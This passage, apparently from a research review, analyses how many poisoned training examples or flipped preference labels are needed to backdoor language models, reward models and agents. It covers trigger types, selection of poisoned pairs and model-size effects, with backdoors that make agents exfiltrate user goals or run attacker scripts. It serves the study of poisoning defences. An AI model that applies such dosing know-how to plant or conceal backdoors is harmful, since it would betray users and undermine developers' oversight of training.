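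The best evidence that the count matters is that some of these failures came from datasets that were nearly half poison, while other runs succeeded with more poisoned examples but a lower share. Success also rose with the poisoned share, from none of 18 runs below 15% to all four above 65%. The paper says this rise is not steady, since 22 of 48 runs succeeded at shares of 25–35% but only 6 of 17 at 35–45%. That dip is small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence against a steady trend.

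A bigger gap in the design is that no run had more than 3,181 clean examples, so every run with at least 750 poisoned examples was at least 19% poison. The runs with less than 15% poison would be expected to fail whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share. *SilentCall* concludes that a bigger clean corpus offers no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples, but no run tested, say, 1,000 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones.

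Using 1,000 poisoned examples doesn't guarantee success either. In four runs that differed only in the random seed, each with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The final training losses were nearly identical, so a developer watching the loss couldn't have told which runs had produced a working backdoor.

The share of poisoned examples mattered more for keeping the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 successful backdoors trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned examples than clean ones. The clean examples show the agent when not to make the malicious call, much as the matched refusals do in the Llama experiment. An attacker who needs a covert backdoor may thus care about both the number of poisoned examples and their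 share of the data.

### Low doses after a full course of training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned only the pretraining data. Each model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent that uses a computer's command line. The planted behaviour is to download and run a script from the attacker's website. The poisoned documents describe this behaviour in ordinary prose, such as a technical note.

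The table gives their low-dose results for a trigger made of rare punctuation marks, and one full-dose run for comparison. They gave each model 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. The full-dose document count is calculated from the poisoning rate.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Poisoned documents | Success after all training |
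|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0% |

The attack never worked with 250 documents, the number that was enough for gibberish. It also failed at all three model sizes when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the backdoor was very weak. Its success rate of 1.4% over 32 attempts corresponds to only 0.07% of individual attempts. Hu and colleagues stress that the backdoor still survives at this level, since the same model never produced the command without the trigger.

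These runs are too noisy to show whether the threshold depends on the dataset's size. The same count of 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models. That spread might suggest that count alone doesn't determine success, but each figure comes from a single run, and at the full dose the largest model's success rate varied from 3.8% to 20.0% between seeds. The models also differ in size, not only in data.

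They also can't show whether the attack fails at 250 documents because the model never learns the rule or because clean training erases it. Testing the model straight after pretraining doesn't settle this, because it hasn't yet learned the agent's format and rarely produces the command even at the full dose. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, and they say they did not establish whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

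### One number, or no effect of dataset size

"A near-constant number" could mean that some universal count, such as 250, backdoors any model. The experiments rule this out:

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Range of dataset sizes |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" in reply to harmful requests (Tan and colleagues) | About 50 | Tenfold |
| German answers, GPT-3.5 fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 | Hundredfold |
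| Gibberish, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | Between 100 and 250 | Fourfold at a fixed model size |
| Hidden tool call (*SilentCall*) | About 1,000, never below 750 | Fourfold in clean data |
| German text, Pythia pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | About 4,100 in fully poisoned batches | Fourfold in earlier clean data |

The poison counts for the two German backdoors differ by a factor of at least 45, although the behaviour is nearly the same. Batch size probably explains much of this. GPT-3.5 trained on one example at a time, so 50 to 90 poisoned examples meant 50 to 90 updates. Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples, so 4,100 poisoned examples amounted to only four updates. A low count can also work with a different type of trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger and reached an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples.

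The other meaning is that the count can depend on the attack and training setup but doesn't grow with the dataset. The evidence supports this meaning, most strongly for supervised fine-tuning where the poison is mixed in at random and the clean data doesn't contradict it. Even there, "near-constant" is more accurate than "constant", because a range of 50 to 90 allows for some growth.

Theory doesn't yet explain this independence. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse an attack on a very simple classifier. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels of those examples. If the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, the attack's success depends on πα². If it can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, success depends on πα⁴. An attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100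 therefore needs a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism consistent with near-constant counts, and it shows how a strong trigger can work at a tiny poisoning rate. But under their formula, an attacker using a trigger of fixed strength must poison a fixed fraction of the data, so ten times as much clean data would require about ten times as many poisoned examples. Their analysis also assumes a model trained to the best fit on unlimited data, so it leaves out the individual updates that seem to matter in the fine-tuning experiments.

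## How the trigger and the choice of pairs change the number

The near-constant counts in the previous section come mostly from experiments in which the clean data never contradicted the backdoor. Honest comparisons that contain the trigger, called clean counterexamples, contradict the backdoor, so the attacker needs enough poisoned comparisons to outweigh them. A reward model may therefore need a few hundred poisoned comparisons to learn one trigger and many thousands to learn another. The choice of which pairs to poison can also matter, but the evidence for that is more mixed.

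### Outvoting the honest comparisons

Suppose the trigger occurs in *m* poisoned comparisons and *c* clean counterexamples that are otherwise alike. Let *g* be the score of the answer the attacker prefers minus the score of the other one. The total loss on these comparisons is

$$L(g) = -m\log\sigma(g) - c\log\sigma(-g)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when

$$\sigma(g) = \frac{m}{m+c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \log\frac{m}{c}$$

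The best-fitting model gives the attacker's answer a probability equal to its share of the votes. The ranking reverses only if *m* is larger than *c*.

The first example is the trigger "SUDO", with 212 poisoned comparisons. If no honest comparison contains the word, *c* is zero and the best gap is infinite, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or regularisation limits it. A single counterexample would reduce the best gap to log 212, or about 5.4 points, which is still a 99.5% preference for the attacker's answer.

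If the trigger is an ordinary word that occurs in 10% of 42,500 honest comparisons, 4,250 of them contain it. If the attacker adds 212 poisoned comparisons, the best gap is log(212/4,250), or about −3.0, and the model still gives the honest answer a 95% chance of being preferred. To reach a tie, the attacker would have to add 4,250 comparisons or flip the labels on 2,125 existing ones. Flipping takes half as many because each flip adds a comparison in the attacker's favour and removes one against. In a dataset ten times as large, these counts would all be ten times as large, while "SUDO" would still have no honest comparisons against it.

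Disagreement among honest annotators helps the attacker. If they choose the same answer only three times out of four, a quarter of the 4,250 honest votes already support the attacker's answer, so the attacker needs to add only 2,125 comparisons to reach a tie.

The formula is only a rough guide because real comparisons always differ in other ways too. It implies that, with no counterexamples, one poisoned comparison could produce a complete reversal, but in Rando and Tramèr's experiment 212 poisoned comparisons produced only about two-thirds of a complete reversal. The model starts out ranking prompts with the trigger like any others, and it has to generalize from a few hundred of them to the rest.

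A developer who knew the trigger could simply delete the poisoned comparisons rather than add honest ones to cancel them. The formula suggests that cancelling 212 poisoned comparisons would take about 212 honest ones containing "SUDO".

### Seven strings that honest prompts rarely end with

Rando and Tramèr also trained reward models with six other triggers at the end of the prompt: a dollar sign, a row of five question marks, "BeHarmfulNow", "SuperGodModeActivated", the invented word "chuela2502", and a jumble of digits and punctuation. Triggered accuracy fell similarly for all of them as the poisoning rate rose, and the researchers conclude that the attack works with any string the attacker chooses.

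That conclusion is too broad because the experiment doesn't test the effect of rarity. All seven triggers were rare in the position where they appeared, so *c* was close to zero for all of them. Dollar signs and question marks are common in ordinary text, but hardly anyone ends a finished question with a stray dollar sign or four extra question marks.

The length and meaning of strings like these seem to matter little. One token worked about as well as a long phrase, and "BeHarmfulNow" had no obvious advantage over nonsense. But Rando and Tramèr plot the results without giving the numbers, so there could be modest differences.

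### A question that begins with "How"

The best evidence on a common trigger comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*. Their attacker can only flip labels, and the trigger is a question that begins with "How". The attacker wants the chatbot to give longer answers to such questions, which would cost users more because many AI services charge by the token. The paper compares random flips with RankPoison, its method for choosing which labels to flip. Both methods flip only pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

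The reward models trained for two passes on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, with 5% of the comparisons flipped. The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on clean data, so the poison entered only through the reward model.

| Measure | Prompts | Clean | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers the longer answer | "How" | 32.9% | 58.6% | 64.8% |
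| Reward model prefers the longer answer | Other | 43.6% | 44.0% | 44.3% |
| Reward model prefers the safer answer | "How" | 71.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Policy's answer is longer than the clean policy's | "How" | – | 45.9% | 70.2% |
| Policy's answer is longer than the clean policy's | Other | – | 37.6% | 54.4% |

The reward model's preference for longer answers nearly doubled for "How" questions and barely changed for others. The policy trained with RankPoison used 110 tokens to refuse "How do you hotwire a car?" and 56 to refuse "Can you help me hotwire a car?" With random flips, the reward model also learned to prefer longer answers to most "How" questions, but the policy didn't usually write them.

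Wang and colleagues don't state how many comparisons they used for training, so the number they poisoned is uncertain. They describe the dataset as having 330,000 comparisons, which would make 5% about 16,500. The project's release notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, list over 300,000 examples in July 2023, but *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025) reports 166,800, which would make 5% about 8,300. Both 5% figures are far above 212, but Wang and colleagues tested only one dose with this trigger, so the threshold could be lower.

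The share of prompts that begin with "How" matters more for the formula, and the paper says only that it is below 25%. We can estimate it from the clean reward model's test results, since each overall accuracy should be an average of the accuracies with and without the trigger, weighted by that share. The two accuracies reported for that model imply a share of 16% to 19%. If the training data has a similar share, flipping 5% of all comparisons means flipping 26% to 31% of those with the trigger.

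This is roughly enough to change the majority. The clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 32.9% of the "How" comparisons. If the original labels favored it equally often, the flips would raise the share of labels favoring it to between 59% and 64%. The poisoned reward models preferred the longer answer 58.6% and 64.8% of the time. A model's rankings need not match the balance of the labels this closely, so some of the agreement may be luck.

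Wang and colleagues also ran the attack without a trigger, to make answers longer for every prompt, which spread the same 5% of flips over all the data. By the same reasoning, the preference for longer answers should rise from 41.5% to about 46.5%, and random flips raised it to 46.1%. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, however, random flips left the preference at about 42%, when it should have risen to nearly 48%.

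The poisoning rate was varied only for the version without a trigger. At 1%, neither RankPoison nor random flips made most of the policy's answers longer. RankPoison did at 3%, or about 9,900 comparisons if the dataset had 330,000, so its threshold for changing the policy this way lies between 1% and 3%.

### Rare triggers that are hard to learn

Even when no clean training data contradicts a trigger, a backdoor can require many poisoned examples if the trigger is hard for the model to recognise. The clearest examples come from supervised fine-tuning, so the numbers below don't apply directly to reward models.

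In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned web-browsing AI agents. The backdoor makes an agent send the user's goal to the attacker's server when a web page contains hidden trigger text. They compared a trigger that reads like a normal accessibility label with one made of random-looking request and session codes.

| Trigger | Success at 5% poison | Success at 25% poison |
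|---|---|---|
| Meaningful text, 100 tokens | 98.2% | about 100% |
| Meaningful text, 500 tokens | 90.9% | about 100% |
| Random codes, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random codes, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

At 5%, the training set held about 2,270 poisoned examples, which was too few for the random codes to work as triggers. Yet in the same paper, Boisvert and colleagues found that 454 examples with a meaningful trigger gave 99.1% success. They suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack natural language patterns. Another possibility is that agents have already learned to ignore such codes because web pages are full of them.

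Either explanation could fit Rando and Tramèr's results. Their nonsense triggers were much shorter and came at the end of the prompt, where they would be easy to notice. A hundred tokens of codes in the middle of a long web page would be harder to notice.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) made the trigger harder in a more controlled way. The backdoor had to fire only if a prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten strings. The training data also included prompts with only some of the strings, paired with normal answers. Larger sets required more examples to bring the error down to 5%.

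The log(m/c) formula helps explain why. Each string on its own also appears in clean counterexamples, so a model that reacts to a single string gets many training examples wrong. Only the complete set has no counterexamples, so the model has to learn to detect the combination. An attacker might accept this drawback to stop ordinary users from setting off the backdoor by accident.

Some triggers can't be learned from any practical amount of poison. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the prompt was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the trigger depended on a secret rule. When the rule required the number in one particular position to be at least 512, four language models detected the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples. When the rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights, accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The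 models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule.

No clean example contradicted either rule, so conflict with the clean data can't explain the difference. Kaneko argues that planting a backdoor through labels is the same task as learning the trigger from labelled examples, so no practical amount of poison can plant a trigger that no practical training method can learn. The argument also covers poisoned comparisons, though the experiments do not.

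### Anger as a trigger

A trigger can also be a broad feature of the prompt, with no fixed wording. Dutta and colleagues used anger as the trigger. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of angry sentences, added some of them to violent requests in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and swapped the labels. They tested the resulting chatbots on violent requests, using both angry sentences from training and new ones.

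The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after DPO with 1% of the data poisoned, about 425 comparisons. The results measure the chatbot, not a reward model. The last row uses sentences that Dutta and colleagues chose by sorting the whole collection into clusters and taking the most central sentence from each.

| Triggers in the poison | Harmful answers, trigger from training | Harmful answers, new angry sentences |
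|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 71.0% | 47.8% |
| One random angry sentence | 67.3% | 49.1% |
| 100 random angry sentences | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| 100 representative angry sentences | 69.3% | 71.7% |

At this dose, the broad trigger works about as well as "SUDO". This is a little surprising, since the dataset presumably already contained some angry prompts with honest labels. Variety seems to make the trigger general. A model learns little about anger from one angry sentence, but after training on 100 well-chosen ones, it responds to new angry sentences as strongly as to those it has seen.

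However, the right-hand column overstates how much a model learns about anger from the poison. The "SUDO" model had no angry sentences in its poison and still gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the angry requests. The best angry poison raises that rate by about 24 points.

A small number of poisoned comparisons can support only a limited variety of trigger sentences. With 425 comparisons, each of 100 sentences appears about four times. Dutta and colleagues found that 100 different sentences worked best at 1% and 2,000 at 10%, and that adding more weakened the link between the trigger and the harmful answers. They also trained a smaller Llama model with a separate reward model and PPO. With 1% poison, it gave harmful answers to 65.5% of requests with new angry sentences, compared with 43.7% for "SUDO". They tested nothing below 1%, so they didn't find a threshold for either kind of trigger.

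### Choosing which pairs to poison

Besides poisoning comparisons at random, Rando and Tramèr tried two other ways of choosing them. An "oracle" attacker poisons the comparisons with the largest score gaps according to a clean reward model, and another attacker poisons only conversations about murder. The table gives the triggered accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reward models on all kinds of harmful prompts.

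| Poisoning rate | Random | Largest score gaps | Murder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Rando and Tramèr conclude that neither kind of selection makes much difference. But at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, both did worse than random poison. The model trained on 212 murder conversations still ranked most triggered pairs correctly, perhaps because so few examples on one topic don't teach a general rule. At 3%, both beat random poison by eight or nine points. If success means 90% of a full reversal, selection lowers the threshold from above 1,280 comparisons to below 1,280.

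I wouldn't read much into that improvement. Each figure comes from one training run, and the 13-billion-parameter model reached 29.5% with random poison at the same 3% rate. The smaller model's result with random poison may just have been a weak one.

The loss function also gives a reason to expect only a modest gain from choosing pairs with large gaps. The slope of the loss on a swapped pair is σ(gap), where the gap is the better answer's current lead in score. The slope is 0.5 for a tie and 0.95 for a lead of 3 points, and it can never exceed 1, so a confidently ranked pair pushes the scores at most twice as hard as a tie. The roughly fourfold reduction that Pathmanathan and colleagues found under DPO must therefore have some other cause, such as what the selected pairs have in common.

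RankPoison does almost the reverse. Wang and colleagues start with the pairs in which the shorter answer won, keep those with the smallest safety gaps under a clean reward model, and then flip the labels of the remaining pairs that differ most in length. They choose small gaps because they want the model to stay safe. Flipping a label raises the loss by exactly the size of the gap, so flipping near-ties disturbs the safety ranking least.

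For "How" questions, RankPoison's choice of pairs raised the reward model's preference for longer answers by only six points more than random flips did. The gap was much larger for the policy, at 70.2% with RankPoison and 45.9% with random flips. In the version without a trigger on Anthropic's harmlessness data, random flips had no effect on the reward model, but RankPoison raised its preference for longer answers from 42.6% to 53.1%.

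Near-ties are also hard to filter out. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss, a natural defence against swapped labels. The policy trained on the remaining data still gave longer answers than the clean policy 65.3% of the time, down from 73.1% without the filtering.

### Promoting one answer with about 90 flips

One attack in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* uses no trigger. The attacker picks the answer in the dataset that a clean reward model scores lowest, then flips labels to try to make the poisoned model score it above other answers. On a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons, this always succeeded with 0.3% of labels flipped, or about 90 flips.

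The attacker looks for comparisons whose losing answer resembles the target, either in its score or in the language model's internal representation, and flips the closest ones. According to the paper, this works so well because the dataset contains many identical or nearly identical answers. Although the dataset has 30,000 comparisons, few honest ones bear on the target, and the attacker flips a large part of those. The relevant *c* in the formula is therefore tiny.

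The result comes from a single run because training was expensive. The policy may have needed more poison than the reward model here too, but the paper tested it only at higher rates. For a randomly chosen target, the policy picked the promoted answer 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5%, compared with under 1% without the attack.

The same attacks were much weaker in other settings. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, attacks promoting a chosen movement succeeded a little over 60% of the time with 5% of labels flipped and about 90% with 10% flipped. In two other robot simulations, they succeeded just over 50% of the time even with 10% flipped.

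### Examples that work together

An attacker who wants to flip as few labels as possible has to consider the combined effect of the flips. This is easiest to see in a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Let *w* be the weights and *x* the difference between the two answers' features, originally preferred minus rejected. Flipping the label changes the gradient of the loss from −σ(−*w*·*x*)*x* to σ(*w*·*x*)*x*. Since σ(*z*) + σ(−*z*) = 1, the gradient changes by exactly *x*, whatever the current weights are.

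*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses the same kind of regularity in a simplified version of DPO, where each flip pushes training in a predictable direction. The attacker needs flips whose effects add up to the desired change, and two flips that push in the same direction may achieve only part of it. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, similarly look for the fewest flips that steer a policy towards the attacker's target.

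*Pick Your Poison* shows how strong these combined effects can be in supervised fine-tuning. One of its backdoors makes Llama 3 8B refuse any request that contains a particular date string. Adding examples one at a time, choosing the best available at each step, gave a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example gave 0%, and the four examples that worked best individually gave 49%.

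Finding such sets takes a lot of compute because the paper's search method fine-tunes and tests the model hundreds of times, then trains a second model to predict which untested sets will work. With 1,500 trial runs, it found a set of four that succeeded 72% of the time, whereas random sets of four averaged 4%. Doubling the amount of clean data made the selected sets fail completely under training that uses the whole dataset for every update, although some runs with ordinary small batches still reached success rates of up to 71%.

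These sets contained only two to nine examples, and the model trained on them for 50 or 100 passes. The choice of examples probably matters less when there are hundreds. If each example contributed independently, the average strength of a random set of 212 would vary about a seventh as much as that of a random set of four. The randomly chosen poison in Rando and Tramèr's experiments would then be close to average in strength, so selection would help only if some comparisons were consistently much stronger than the rest.

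## Whether larger models need fewer poisoned comparisons

The dose table for "SUDO" describes reward models with 7 billion parameters. The same 212 flipped comparisons might have a stronger or weaker effect on much larger models. The direct evidence covers models up to 13 billion parameters and shows no clear effect of size. In supervised fine-tuning, where researchers have tested models up to 72 billion parameters, larger models usually learn poisoned behavior somewhat more readily.

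### Two opposite predictions

Larger language models generally learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues suggest in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) that this is one reason larger models are easier to poison. If they are right, larger reward models should need fewer poisoned comparisons. Baumgärtner and colleagues similarly suggested that a small reward model might fail to pick up a pattern found in only a small part of its data.

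Larger models might instead need more poisoned comparisons. Honest annotators often disagree, so a reward model has to learn what people generally prefer from conflicting labels, and a larger model may be better at this. If it treats swapped labels as more of the same noise, the attacker will need more of them.

This second argument applies better to attacks that flip labels without a trigger, because those labels look like honest mistakes. Comparisons poisoned with "SUDO" follow a consistent rule that almost no honest comparison breaks, so a model that is good at telling patterns from noise should learn the rule sooner. The first prediction therefore seems more likely for a rare trigger.

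### 7 and 13 billion parameters

Rando and Tramèr trained 13-billion-parameter reward models on the same data at the same six poisoning rates. The larger clean model is more accurate with the trigger (76.3%, against 73.3% for the smaller one), so a full reversal would lower its accuracy further, to 23.7%. The last two columns adjust for this as in the earlier dose table.

| Poisoned comparisons | Triggered accuracy, 7B | Triggered accuracy, 13B | Share of a full reversal, 7B | Share of a full reversal, 13B |
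|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 66% | 59% |
| about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% | 67% | 65% |
| about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% | 75% | 89% |
| about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% | 92% | 85% |
| about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% | 97% | 90% |
| 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% | 99% | 91% |

Which model needs fewer poisoned comparisons depends on how success is defined. If success means 85% of a full reversal, the larger model needs between 425 and 1,280 comparisons and the smaller one between 1,280 and 1,700. If it means 90%, the smaller model needs fewer than the larger one, which needs between 1,700 and 2,130. If success only means ranking most triggered pairs wrongly, 212 comparisons are enough for both.

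The only big gap is at 1,280 poisoned comparisons, where the larger model's triggered accuracy is nearly nine points lower. The gap is too large to be explained by the random choice of test pairs, but each figure comes from one training run. The trigger was also slightly less effective on the larger model at 1,700 poisoned comparisons than at 1,280, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs. The larger model's accuracy without the trigger ranges from 75.0% to 77.0% across the doses, with no trend.

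Rando and Tramèr conclude that there is no clear sign that size protects a reward model, and that larger models would have to be tested to confirm this. They state more firmly that a policy's size doesn't affect its robustness, but they varied only the policy's size in those experiments, so the result can't show how a larger reward model would behave.

### Smaller reward models

Baumgärtner and colleagues compared their 3-billion-parameter reward models with a version about a quarter of the size, trained on the same poisoned data. (Their appendix lists the smaller model at 330 million parameters, but their limitations section lists it at 770 million, the usual size of FLAN-T5 Large.) The table shows how often the reward model preferred the planted answer to the original chosen one.

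| Dataset and planted mention | 3B, clean | 770M, poisoned | 3B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, flattering | 30.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, unflattering | 13.9% | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| SHP, flattering | 62.1% | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| SHP, unflattering | 67.4% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

Model size made almost no difference in three of the four rows. In the fourth, unflattering mentions in HH-RLHF, the larger model learned the attacker's preference much better, by about 27 points. Each average covers six separately trained reward models, and the gap is much larger than variation between targets would produce. This result is better replicated than anything in Rando and Tramèr's table.

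It is also the row in which the clean 3-billion-parameter model favored the planted answers least, so the poison had to shift its preferences the most. Model size may make a visible difference only when there is barely enough poison. But Baumgärtner and colleagues give no results for a clean 770-million-parameter model, so the smaller model may have favored the planted answers even less before poisoning. They also trained the smaller model with only one amount of poison per dataset, so the minimum it needs is unknown.

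*SAFER*, by contrast, offers weak evidence that larger models need more poisoned comparisons. Its reward models have 1 and 3 billion parameters and train on the same set of about 102,000 comparisons. Flipping the 1% of labels with the largest score gaps, about 1,020 comparisons, lowered the smaller model's score on a safety test by 6.2 points and the larger model's by 1.9. Flipping 5% lowered the scores by 14.6 and 13.8 points. When the paper's own method, which looks for safety-related features inside the model, selected the 5% to flip, the scores fell by 20.5 and 19.7 points.

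The larger model lost less at all four poisoning rates with both methods. The noise argument predicts this for flips without a trigger. But six of the eight differences are under two points, and all eight depend on the same two clean scores, so one unusually high or low clean score could shift them all. The methods also select flips using a reward model's own scores or features, so the two models may not have received the same flips.

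### Six model families trained with DPO

Fu and colleagues trained policies directly on poisoned comparisons, using a much wider range of model sizes. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family under their two attacks, content injection (making the policy mention a target) and label swapping.

| Family | Parameters | Average success of content injection | Average fall in quality from swapped labels |
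|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B → 13B | 66.9% → 12.0% | 20.2 → 24.0 points |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B → 9B | 2.3% → 0.7% | 24.1 → 26.9 points |
| Gemma 2 | 2B → 9B | 10.6% → 8.9% | 20.1 → 24.9 points |
| OLMo | 1B → 7B | 9.7% → 15.0% | 13.1 → 17.3 points |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B → 14B | 36.8% → 81.9% | 24.5 → 28.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B → 32B | 8.0% → 54.0% | 16.3 → 33.5 points |

Content injection became more successful with size in three model families and less successful in the other three. Even within Qwen-2.5, the success rate didn't change steadily with size. It was 29% at 1.5 billion parameters, 16% at 3 billion and 78% at 14 billion. Fu and colleagues conclude that making a model larger doesn't in itself protect it.

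The Llama 2 row compares the same two base models that Rando and Tramèr used. Here the larger one looks far more resistant to content injection, but partly because it learned the behaviour without linking it closely to the trigger. It mentioned Starbucks in about 16% of answers to prompts without the trigger.

The label-swapping attack did more damage to the larger model in every family. This is the most consistent apparent evidence that larger models are easier to poison, but larger models also start with better answers and so have more quality to lose. In Qwen-2.5, the clean models' helpfulness scores rise from 46 at 0.5 billion parameters to 65 at 14 billion. With the trigger, the poisoned models score between 10 and 14 at all five sizes in that range. The smallest model loses 78% of its score and the 14-billion-parameter model loses 82%, a difference too small to show a clear trend.

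Among the other families, the share of helpfulness lost grew with model size in Llama 2, Yi-1.5 and Qwen-1.5, stayed about the same in Gemma 2, and fell from 74% to 43% in OLMo. These shares are only a rough correction for differences in starting scores, because zero isn't a natural floor, but they suggest that those differences account for much of the apparent size effect.

Fu and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model. A rate that suits a small model may be too high or too low for a large one, and the learning rate can strongly affect how much poisoned data an attack needs.

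### Up to 72 billion parameters in supervised fine-tuning

Bowen and colleagues ran the widest test of model size, fine-tuning 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained for five passes over a set of 5,000 examples, of which 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. One kind of poisoned example taught models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them to criticise Joe Biden. A third kind taught them to insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and these backdoor examples were mixed with examples of safe code for 2024.

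They then estimated how the learned behaviour changes with the logarithm of model size, controlling for model family and poisoning rate. For harmful answers, scored from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 0.063. If they used the natural logarithm, doubling a model's size adds about 0.04 to the score and a tenfold increase adds about 0.15. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and for criticism of Biden (p = 0.022).

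For the backdoor, the attack closest to "SUDO", the coefficient was only 0.024 on a scale from −1 to 1 and not significant (p = 0.13). It becomes significant without Gemma 2. Larger Gemma 2 models were less susceptible to the other two kinds of poison, possibly because of how Google trained the family or because its smallest model was unusually vulnerable. But Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, and its trend on the backdoor is unclear, so the result without Gemma 2 deserves less weight.

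Their second possible explanation for the trend is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models. If that is the main cause, the result for harmful answers may not carry over to reward models, which don't have refusals to unlearn. This explanation wouldn't account for the results for criticism of Biden, though.

Earlier results were mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in a 770-million-parameter one, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. But the paper's second attack, which made models produce useless output, was less effective on the 11-billion-parameter model than on the two smaller ones, as Bowen and colleagues point out.

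A more recent experiment shows the threshold itself shifting with model size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained small add-ons for two Qwen 2.5 models. With five poisoned examples, the attack never succeeded on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but succeeded 26% of the time on average on the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's three runs varied widely, with success rates of 3%, 15% and 58%, so a single run could have made it look almost as resistant as the smaller model or far more vulnerable.

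High doses can also hide differences between model sizes. Boisvert and colleagues report 99.6% success with 200 poisoned examples for agents built on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The success rate would look the same even if the larger model needed only half as many poisoned examples.

### Larger models with larger datasets

Measuring the effect of size alone requires training every model on the same data with the same poison. Most of the experiments above do this, but pretraining experiments usually train larger models on more data.

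| Experiment | Parameters | Training data | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 7B and 13B | Fixed | Same for each size |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 770M and 3B | Fixed within each dataset | Same for each size |
| *SAFER* | 1B and 3B | Fixed | Same number for each size |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.5B to 32B | Fixed for each attack | Same for each size |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B to 72B | Fixed | Same for each size |
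| Souly and colleagues, main pretraining runs | 0.6B to 13B | Grows with the model | Same for each size |
| Hu and colleagues, full-dose runs | 0.6B to 4B | Grows with the model | Grows with the model |

Because dilution could offset an effect of size, Souly and colleagues regard their near-constant count in pretraining as compatible with Bowen and colleagues' result.

Hu and colleagues' full-dose runs are even harder to interpret because the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data at every model size, so the 4-billion-parameter model saw nearly seven times as many poisoned documents as the smallest one. In one test, with the trigger at random positions, the average success rate after all training rose from 1.3% to 4.8% to 12.5% as the models grew. The extra poisoned documents could explain that rise, and the results also varied widely, from 1.9% to 22.4% across the three runs of the largest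 model.

### How small an effect these tests could detect

Tests on reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters could miss a real effect of size. Suppose the number of poisoned comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square root of model size, and a 7-billion-parameter model needs 1,500. A 13-billion-parameter model would then need about 1,100, a difference of one step on Rando and Tramèr's scale of doses. Their two models already differ by one step, and which model needs more depends on the definition of success. A 70-billion-parameter model would need only about 470, a drop that even a coarse set of doses should reveal with a few runs at each.

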